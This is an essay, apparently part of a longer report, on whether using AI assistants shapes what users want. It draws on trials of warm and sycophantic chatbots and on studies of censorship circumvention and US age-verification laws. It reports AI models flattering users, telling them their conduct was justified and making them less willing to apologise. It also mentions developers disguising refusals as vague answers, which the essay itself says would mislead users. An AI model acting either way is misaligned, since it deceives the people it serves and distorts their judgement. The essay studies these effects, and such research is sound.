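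Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship were all highest at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1. A month with a warm assistant rather than a cold one had no detectable effect on users' emotional or social health. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

The last row of the table matters most for the exposure test because it covers AI companionship in general rather than the assistant participants had used. The 5.8-point gap between the two groups could mean that warm assistants increased interest in companionship, that cold ones reduced it, or both. Participants answered at the final session, and nobody checked later whether they had installed a companion app, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the difference lasted. Among people who had only one conversation, the same gap was 1.3 points a month later, which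 is small enough to be due to chance.

### Wanting something more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results by distinguishing liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two normally rise and fall together, but in 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that repeated use of addictive drugs separates them by making the brain more sensitive to cues that predict the drug, so that craving can grow while pleasure stays the same or falls. Many people have a milder version of this with their phones, which they keep checking even when they no longer enjoy it much.

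Usage can be a poor measure of preference. People decide to open an app before they find out how enjoyable the session will be, so usage reflects how much they want to open it rather than how much they enjoy it. Suppose a woman rates her conversations with an assistant at 70 out of 100 and has three a week. Two months later she rates them at 60 but has one every day. Her use has more than doubled, and an observer with only the usage data would conclude that the product suits her better than before.

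It also weakens Hayek's defence of learned wants. A desire for Jane Austen's novels is worth satisfying because readers enjoy them. That reason applies less if a product makes people want it more but enjoy it less.

The trial shows only a mild form of this. Participants' ratings of the warm assistants as engaging fell by about 3 points over 20 sessions but were still higher than their ratings of the cold ones. Nothing suggests that people were seeking out an assistant they disliked. The trial also could not show how much they would have chosen to use it, because they were paid to keep to a set schedule. The main measure of wanting was weekly sadness, and much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the assistant. Some may also have been sorry that the study was ending, although that would affect every group.

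Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44 per cent did so. The rate was highest with moderately warm versions, but it was also raised at the coldest setting. Overall, warm and cold versions did not clearly differ.

The researchers then sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Wanting rose while liking fell for 23 per cent of them, but about a quarter would show this pattern if everyone's ratings drifted up or down at random. A more informative comparison is between the assigned versions of the assistant. The pattern was roughly four percentage points more common among people given a warm assistant than among those given a cold one.

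### Flattery

Warmth and flattery are hard to separate. When Kirk and colleagues tested their model on standard questions, its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = 1.5. Two other research groups have studied sycophancy directly.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with an AI model. The model treated the user's behaviour as justified for half of them and as unjustified for the other half. Another 804 people read a dispute described on Reddit, imagined they had posted it, and saw one AI response. The table gives the differences between the flattered participants and the others.

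| Measure | Own conflict | Dispute from Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (1 to 7) | +1.04 | +2.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (1 to 7) | −0.49 | −1.45 |
| Trust in the model's competence | 8% higher | 6% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in the journal Science under the same title. They reported three experiments with 2,405 people and again found that a single conversation made people less willing to repair a conflict.

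These experiments show that an assistant can change a user's judgement, but not that it changed what users want from assistants. If people have always liked hearing that they are right, they will prefer a model that tells them so without any change in their tastes. The 2025 paper also compared a flattering model with a critical one, so some of the 13 per cent could come from people avoiding a model that had just called their behaviour unacceptable.

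In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem by including a neutral assistant. They randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no assistant. Participants with an assistant discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. By the end, those with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. Their preference for friends and family over the assistant was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of participants with the neutral assistant.

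There are two reasons to doubt this apparent change in what people want. The weekly question was about the chatbot each participant was using, so the answers may only reflect that people liked the sycophantic chatbot better. The difference also appeared early and persisted, whereas a taste that developed through use should have grown.

Another result is more consistent with a change in taste. People with the sycophantic assistant became less satisfied with their ordinary social life, rating it 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent about as much time with others. Constant agreement may have raised their standards for friends. But the assistant also gave more self-centred advice, which may have led to worse conversations for people who followed it. The study found no clear effect on intellectual humility or on how well participants felt other people understood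 them.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people briefly try all three assistants and choose one to continue with. Nearly 55 per cent chose the sycophantic one. These people had not spent three weeks with any of the assistants. If the researchers had offered the same choice at the end of the three-week trial, they could have seen whether people used to flattery chose the sycophantic assistant more often than people used to a neutral one.

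### Trying the option one did not choose

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured people's choices before and after exposure. In two experiments, they asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other regardless of their choice. After a five-minute text conversation, participants said which they would choose next time.

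Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1 per cent chose an AI for the future, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that the choice is path-dependent. Most of the gap came from people turning away from AI after talking to a stranger for a few minutes. Based on the group sizes, the share of that group choosing AI fell from about 62 per cent before the conversation to 45.5 per cent after it, while the share in the group that talked to the AI rose only from about 68 to 70.1 per cent.

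This was probably because the stranger was less judgemental than participants had expected. Stigler and Becker could accept this, since a person who wanted a listener who wouldn't judge them has only learned where to find one. But it also means that people's choices can rest on mistaken beliefs about an option they haven't tried. Someone who has only used an assistant with strict rules may misjudge what a looser one is like, and vice versa.

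The same paper analyses a longer trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) first described the trial, which produced over 300,000 messages, and looked at outcomes such as problematic use. Shi and colleagues looked instead at whom participants would choose to discuss personal issues with. Participants answered separately about AI and humans, so they could choose both.

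| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The group that discussed impersonal topics had as much practice with ChatGPT as the other groups but did not become more willing to confide in an AI. General skill with the software therefore can't explain the change in the other groups. Those groups may have learned what confiding in an AI is like, which is harder to distinguish from acquiring a new preference.

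The groups differed before the trial began, though. At the start, 31.6 per cent of those with personal topics would choose AI, compared with 20.2 per cent of those with impersonal ones. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would produce such a gap well under one time in a hundred. Dropout may have caused it. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and people who disliked discussing private matters with a machine may have been quicker to quit when that was their daily task. Shi and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial answers, but that cannot recover the final answers of people who left because they disliked the experience. The rise of almost 12 points may therefore be too high.

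### From warmth to permission

The trials suggest that assistants can affect what people seek from them. The effects are modest, most were measured by questionnaire, and some may reflect learning rather than new tastes. But a month of use changed how many people said they would take a personal matter to an AI, and how likely they thought they were to seek AI companionship. Use could plausibly change other kinds of demand too, including demand for an assistant that rarely refuses.

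The trials of warm and sycophantic assistants do not show that a strict assistant makes people want restricted content less. People came to want more of what those assistants gave them, or at least more of that kind of company, whereas a refusal withholds something. People who go without explicit fiction for a year may lose interest in it or want it more, and these trials cannot show which is more common.

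The cold assistants in Kirk and colleagues' trial are the nearest parallel to an assistant that withholds something. People came to like them better, which suggests that users can get used to a less indulgent assistant. But participants may have got used to a reserved assistant without losing their taste for a friendly one, and the researchers did not let them switch. The cold assistants also answered people's questions, whereas an assistant that refuses a request leaves it unmet.

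No trial seems to have assigned people to stricter or looser assistants for weeks and then measured what they wanted. In the closest experiment, Nahar and colleagues varied how often an AI said it was unable to answer. Participants disliked the individual refusals, but they rated the system about the same overall whether it refused none, two or four of 18 questions. However, the experiment took about 17 minutes, and participants did not choose an assistant afterwards.

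### The missing trial

A better trial would give two groups of adults the same model for six months, with looser rules for one group than for the other. The looser version might allow explicit fiction about imaginary adults and answer harmless requests that the stricter one refuses, while both would refuse to help with serious harm. Price, speed and quality would be identical. After six months, everyone would get a short introduction to both versions and could then switch between them with one click. The introduction matters because people who had used only the stricter version would otherwise know less about what the looser one could do. It would also reduce the difference in skill that confounds most evidence about exposure.

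A third group would make the final choice without having used either version. If this group were left out, a difference between the first two could mean either that the loose version created a taste or that the strict one reduced it.

| Who chooses the loose version more often at the end | What it would support |
|---|---|
| All three groups equally | Fixed demand |
| Those who had the loose version, compared with the other two groups | Use creates demand |
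| Those who had neither or the loose version, compared with those who had the strict one | Strict rules reduce demand |
| Those who had the strict version, compared with the other two groups | Reactance, or curiosity if the difference soon fades |

The researchers should record choices for several months, until any curiosity has worn off. They should also ask all participants at the start how they feel about rules and about the content itself. The answers would help show whether an average result of no difference hides opposite changes in different kinds of users.

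The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing the loose version. If the shares are 40 and 50 per cent, n is about 380. If they are 40 and 45 per cent, it is about 1,530, or nearly 4,600 people across the three groups. A small trial that found no difference would be poor evidence that demand is fixed.

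Dropouts would be a bigger problem here than in the trials of warmth. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people in each group want the loose version regardless of which one they have used, and that 15 of those 30 quit the strict group in frustration. Only 15 of the 85 who remain, or 18 per cent, would then choose the loose version at the end, compared with 30 per cent in the other group. Strict rules would appear to have reduced demand, when they had only driven away people who wanted the loose version. The researchers would need to keep paying and questioning those who left, and offer them the final choice too. They would also have to ask everyone what other assistants they had used, since members of the strict group could open Grok or download an uncensored model.

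## Censorship outside AI: Beijing students and age-verification laws

Nobody has run such a trial with AI assistants, but the economists Chen and Yang ran a similar one with the internet. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), they gave students in Beijing 18 months of free access to websites that the Chinese government blocks, and recorded how the students used it. Other researchers have studied people who lost access to something they were already using, such as Instagram in China or Pornhub in much of the United States.

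### Free access in Beijing

The Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, shut out 9 of the 20 most visited news sites in the world. Anyone could get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes a connection through another country. VPNs were free or cost up to $25 a month, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated them in 2015, yet only about 3 per cent of the country's internet users regularly bought one. Perhaps few people wanted to visit the blocked sites, or perhaps price, slow connections and fear put people off using VPNs.

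Chen and Yang removed most of the obstacles to getting around internet censorship. They recruited 1,807 undergraduates from two universities without mentioning censorship, set aside the 331 who already used a VPN or something similar, and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups. Two groups received a free subscription to one of the best circumvention tools on the market, which took less than a minute to set up.

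One group with the tool and one without it also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months, the encouragement was only a newsletter about blocked news sites. Over the next two months, four quizzes each paid $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find through the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition.

| Group | Students | Activated the tool | Reading the New York Times after the encouragement ended | Access at the end |
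|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free access, with or without encouragement | 513 | Not offered | Not recorded | Under 1% bought the tool |
| Free access only | 313 | 55% | Almost none | About 21% intended to renew |
| Free access and encouragement | 650 | About 69% | 3.4 minutes a week more than with access only | 23% renewed, or 52% counting plans to buy other tools |

Students given access alone showed little interest, despite repeated reminders. Of 100 students who won an account with Youku, a video service like Netflix, 86 activated it within a week, so a general habit of ignoring free offers doesn't explain the low interest. Of the students who activated the tool for bypassing censorship, 27 per cent then hardly used it. Out of every 100 students given access alone, about 40 became active users, and at most two of those regularly read foreign news.

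The active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. About 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used the tool for pornography at least once, although they knew that it logged their activity. The students used the tool for things they already liked and ignored the news, which was available through it at the same price. If the experiment had ended there, it would have supported the view that demand for political news was fixed and very low.

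### What the quizzes changed

The newsletters had almost no effect, but the quizzes increased reading. Encouraged students who had activated the tool read the New York Times for 5.6 minutes a week while the quizzes were running. After the payments stopped in March 2016, they kept reading through the end of the experiment 13 months later. The table's figure of 3.4 extra minutes a week is an average that includes students who never activated the tool. Among active users, the difference was 6.7 minutes a week, about half the time a paying American subscriber spends on the paper's website.

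Their time on the site also rose during major news events, by 157 per cent in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about secret offshore wealth, and by 180 per cent when Donald Trump took a call from Taiwan's president. *Breaching the Great Firewall* (American Economic Association, 2019) also reports that at the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, encouraged students averaged about 9 minutes on the site, while those with access alone averaged about 2.

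This experiment comes closer to meeting the exposure test than any of the AI trials. Both groups had the same tool, the quizzes were assigned at random, and the outcome measured was what people read and paid for over more than a year. It also meets the persistence test, because the students kept reading without the payments that got them started. Skill with the software can't explain the difference, because active users in both groups had plenty of practice.

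What the quizzes changed may have been the students' beliefs rather than their tastes. Chen and Yang explain the result with a model of learning, which in simplified form works as follows. Let b be the benefit a student expects from reading a foreign news site, m the benefit she would actually get, and c the time and trouble it takes. She reads if b > c. Suppose instead that

b < c < m

She would gain from reading but never starts, so she never discovers that b is too low. A payment s gets her to try the site if b + s > c. Reading then moves b towards m, and once b is above c she keeps reading without the payment. The surveys fit this account. Students who received both the encouragement and the tool came to think that foreign outlets were more informative than they had thought, while students who received only the encouragement did not change their opinions of the media.

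Stigler and Becker could accept this whole account, since the student's tastes never change. But anyone who defends fixed demand this way has to give up the claim that uptake reveals what people want, because uptake of foreign news before the quizzes was close to zero among students who later read it voluntarily for a year.

Chen and Yang can't rule out other explanations. The students may have formed a habit, or the first visit may have taken a mental effort they never had to repeat. Exposure may also have made some of them overrate the foreign press. The experiment was not designed to separate a change in beliefs from a change in preferences.

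The experiment also doesn't show that censorship caused the low demand. David Yang, one of the two economists, told the American Economic Association that growing up with a blocked internet could be a powerful reason for it. That is plausible, but every student in the experiment had grown up that way, so they couldn't be compared with students who hadn't. American students might be just as likely to ignore a free subscription to a foreign newspaper. Chen and Yang expect that temporary encouragement could raise news reading in countries without censorship too.

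The 331 students who already had a tool made up 22 per cent of the recruits at the more prestigious university. At the start, they were willing to pay 70 per cent more for uncensored access than the other students. They resemble the people who download uncensored models today, since both groups made the effort without being prompted. The experiment left these students out of the random assignment, so its finding that demand can grow applies to everyone else.

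### Losing Instagram

On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied what Instagram users did next. Many people tag their posts with a location, and anyone who posts to a blocked site from mainland China must be using a VPN or a similar tool. Tagged posts from before and after the block therefore show which users got around it to keep posting.

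In its summary of the results, Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, reports that about 53 per cent of previously active users, an estimated 8 to 16 million people, kept using Instagram. Lantern also reports that one VPN app rose from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China in a single day, and that new Twitter accounts from the mainland increased more than sixfold, although the government had blocked Twitter since 2009.

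Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People get a VPN to continue an old habit, and it also gives them access to every other blocked site with no extra effort. This doesn't require reactance, and there is little sign of it in the figures. If the ban had made Instagram more desirable, its use should have grown, but nearly half of its users stopped. Twitter gained users because it had become easier to reach for people who now had a VPN for another reason.

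About 80 per cent of the accounts the newcomers followed first were about entertainment or sport, so politics was probably not what drew them. But within two days they were discussing Hong Kong as often as established users. This is hard to reconcile with what happened in Beijing, where students given a VPN read almost no foreign news for 18 months.

The protests probably explain some of the difference, since the newcomers joined Twitter when it was full of dramatic news from close to home. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) supports this with evidence that a crisis can also lead people to evade censorship and then come across political material unrelated to the crisis. Chen and Yang may have missed similar reading, because encryption hid what students looked at on Twitter and Facebook. When millions of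 people get VPNs, even a small share turning to politics amounts to many people.

### Age checks for pornography

A Louisiana law that took effect in January 2023 required pornography websites to check visitors' ages with an identity document or something similar. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld the Texas law by six votes to three. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors, including adults, in most of these states. Its biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open.

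Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google Trends, which reports how popular a search is in each state. A simple comparison of searches before and after a law could mistake a national trend for its effect. They therefore built a "synthetic control" for each state, a weighted blend of states without a law whose earlier searches moved in step with it. The estimated effect in week t is

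Y₁ₜ − (w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ)

Here Y₁ₜ is search interest in the state with the law, the other Ys are search interest in the comparison states, and the weights w add up to 1. If the blend tracked the state closely before the law, a gap that opens afterwards is probably due to the law. The researchers registered their plan in advance and repeated the analysis with many other reasonable models.

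In a revised version of their paper, Lang and colleagues report that three months after the age-verification laws passed, searches for the main complying site had fallen by 51 per cent. Searches for the main non-complying site had risen by 48.1 per cent, and searches for VPNs by 23.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that people moved to sites without age checks, but that total consumption probably fell too.

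These percentages can't show how much use moved, because each is measured from a different starting point. Suppose people in a state used to search 1,000 times a week for the complying site and 400 times for its rival. Searches for the complying site would fall by 510, while searches for the rival would rise by only 192. If the rival had also started at 1,000, it would have gained 481, almost the whole loss. The state's total also drops when people turn on a VPN, because Google then records their searches as coming from somewhere else, even if their habits haven't changed.

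The VPN figure is much smaller than some others in circulation. The digital-rights group EFF (2025), for example, cites a rise of 1,150 per cent in Florida after the state's law took effect. A figure for one state around a well-publicised closure can easily be that high if few people wanted a VPN the week before. The estimate by Lang and colleagues is a better guide to lasting behaviour because it covers many states, comes from three months later and allows for what was happening elsewhere.

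In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) measured use directly, with browsing records from about 550,000 American internet users who had agreed to install tracking software. The records included visits made through a VPN, and the researchers knew which state each device was really in. They compared devices in states where Pornhub closed with those in states where it was still open.

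Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 leading adult sites, 50 were on sites that ignored the laws, so that use could continue. Of the 50 hours on complying sites, about 30 continued there, apparently through VPNs, 10 moved to non-complying sites and 10 stopped. About 80 per cent of the use affected by the closures therefore continued. People settled into the new pattern within about a week and kept to it throughout the two-month follow-up.

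By the displacement test, this strongly supports the view that a closure diverts demand without reducing it much. The missing 20 per cent may come from people who wanted pornography as much as before but would not bother with a VPN or an unfamiliar site. But two months is too short to show whether wants fade when access gets harder. The records also leave out private browsing and cover only adults, although lawmakers meant the laws for children. Brown and colleagues report that Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in website traffic data, with visits moving to non-complying sites while total visits to 24 popular sites fell.

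### Never having had something and losing it

The studies suggest that people often don't seek out what they have never had, but do look for a substitute when they lose access to something they use regularly. The Beijing students ignored foreign news until a small payment led them to read it. More than half of Instagram's users got past the block, and Americans continued to spend about 60 per cent as much time on the pornography sites that complied, apparently through VPNs. Hobbs and Roberts also cite an estimate that Americans drank 60 to 70 per cent as much alcohol during Prohibition as before it.

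Instagram and pornography may simply be more appealing than foreign news, whether or not people have used them before. The Beijing students went to pornography without any quizzes, which fits this explanation. But many had probably seen pornography before they got the tool, so habit could also explain their behaviour.

Twitter and Instagram make a closer comparison, since both are foreign social networks that people in China can reach through the same VPN. Before China blocked Instagram, about 0.026 per cent of Chinese internet users were on Twitter, which had been blocked for five years. After the Instagram block, the 8 to 16 million people who stayed on Instagram made up between 1 and 2 per cent of China's roughly 700 million internet users, at least 40 times Twitter's share. Instagram had built a following while it was open. The comparison is still imperfect, because Twitter had a good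 Chinese substitute in Weibo and Instagram may not have had one as good.

If the contrast is real, a developer's early choices matter more than later ones, because most people don't know what they are missing when a restriction has been there from the start, but many switch to other products when one is added later. Users' anger when Replika removed sexual content fits this, though many of them had lost a companion as well as a feature.

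### From media to assistants

People start wanting pornography, news and AI assistants at different points in their lives. Brown and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of American children said they had seen pornography before the age of 13, so most of the adults in their study had probably had the habit for years. Hardly anyone has a comparable habit of using an AI that never refuses, because the assistants most people first used already declined some requests.

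Demand for uncensored models may therefore be a mixture of existing preferences and ones that develop with use. People who already read erotica have a want that predates chatbots, and the pornography studies suggest that they will go to some trouble to satisfy it, though they may not think to ask an assistant. A general wish for an assistant that rarely refuses is more like the Beijing students' interest in foreign news, which was low until they had tried it.

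By this reasoning, announcing an adult mode for ChatGPT alone would do little to interest people who don't already have a taste for it, just as the newsletters did little in Beijing. Getting them to use it for a few weeks might do much more, and the effect might outlast the promotion. Grok's free image editing in January 2026 worked more like the quizzes than the newsletters, because people tried the product instead of just hearing about it.

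Legal risk probably matters less. The students had little reason to fear prosecution for using a VPN, and the American laws penalise websites rather than visitors. Most people who download an uncensored model to write fiction are in a similar position. Someone who wants a sexual image of a real person, or help with a crime, may face much greater risk, so that kind of demand could move elsewhere less readily than the pornography studies suggest. The studies also provide little evidence on age checks, because Pornhub closed in most of these states instead of checking ages. OpenAI therefore can't use them to estimate how many adults would show identification to use an adult mode.

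AI assistants are also harder to replace than pornography sites. One free video site is much like another, but an uncensored model that runs at home usually writes worse than a leading assistant. So fewer people would switch assistants after an equally unpopular restriction than switched pornography sites, even if they wanted the content just as much.

Some restrictions are also easier to notice than others. Instagram's users knew at once that they had lost access, and Pornhub's visitors saw a notice explaining the closure. Censorship of Chinese news is harder to notice because domestic newspapers leave no visible gap where a story is missing. Chen and Yang found that after the government blocked The Economist in April 2016, a group of students in their experiment who noticed the block spent significantly more time reading the magazine. The students were not assigned to notice it, so those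 who did may already have been more interested in the magazine.

An assistant's refusal is usually as obvious as a closed website, so it might provoke more searching for alternatives than silent censorship would. The vague answers that participants liked in Zheng and colleagues' experiment are closer to silent censorship. A developer could reduce demand for uncensored models by hiding its refusals this way, but this would mislead users about what they were getting.

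Developers could test whether people respond differently to losing something than to never having had it, without waiting for a government to block anything. They often release a feature to a random share of users first, and sometimes withdraw it. If a company withdrew a permissive setting after such a trial, it could ask people who had used it, and others who had never been offered it, whether they had since turned to another service for the same content. Both groups would face the same restriction on the same content. If more of the first group had gone elsewhere, having had the setting would be the most likely reason, though some might have gone only because they had learned that such content was available.
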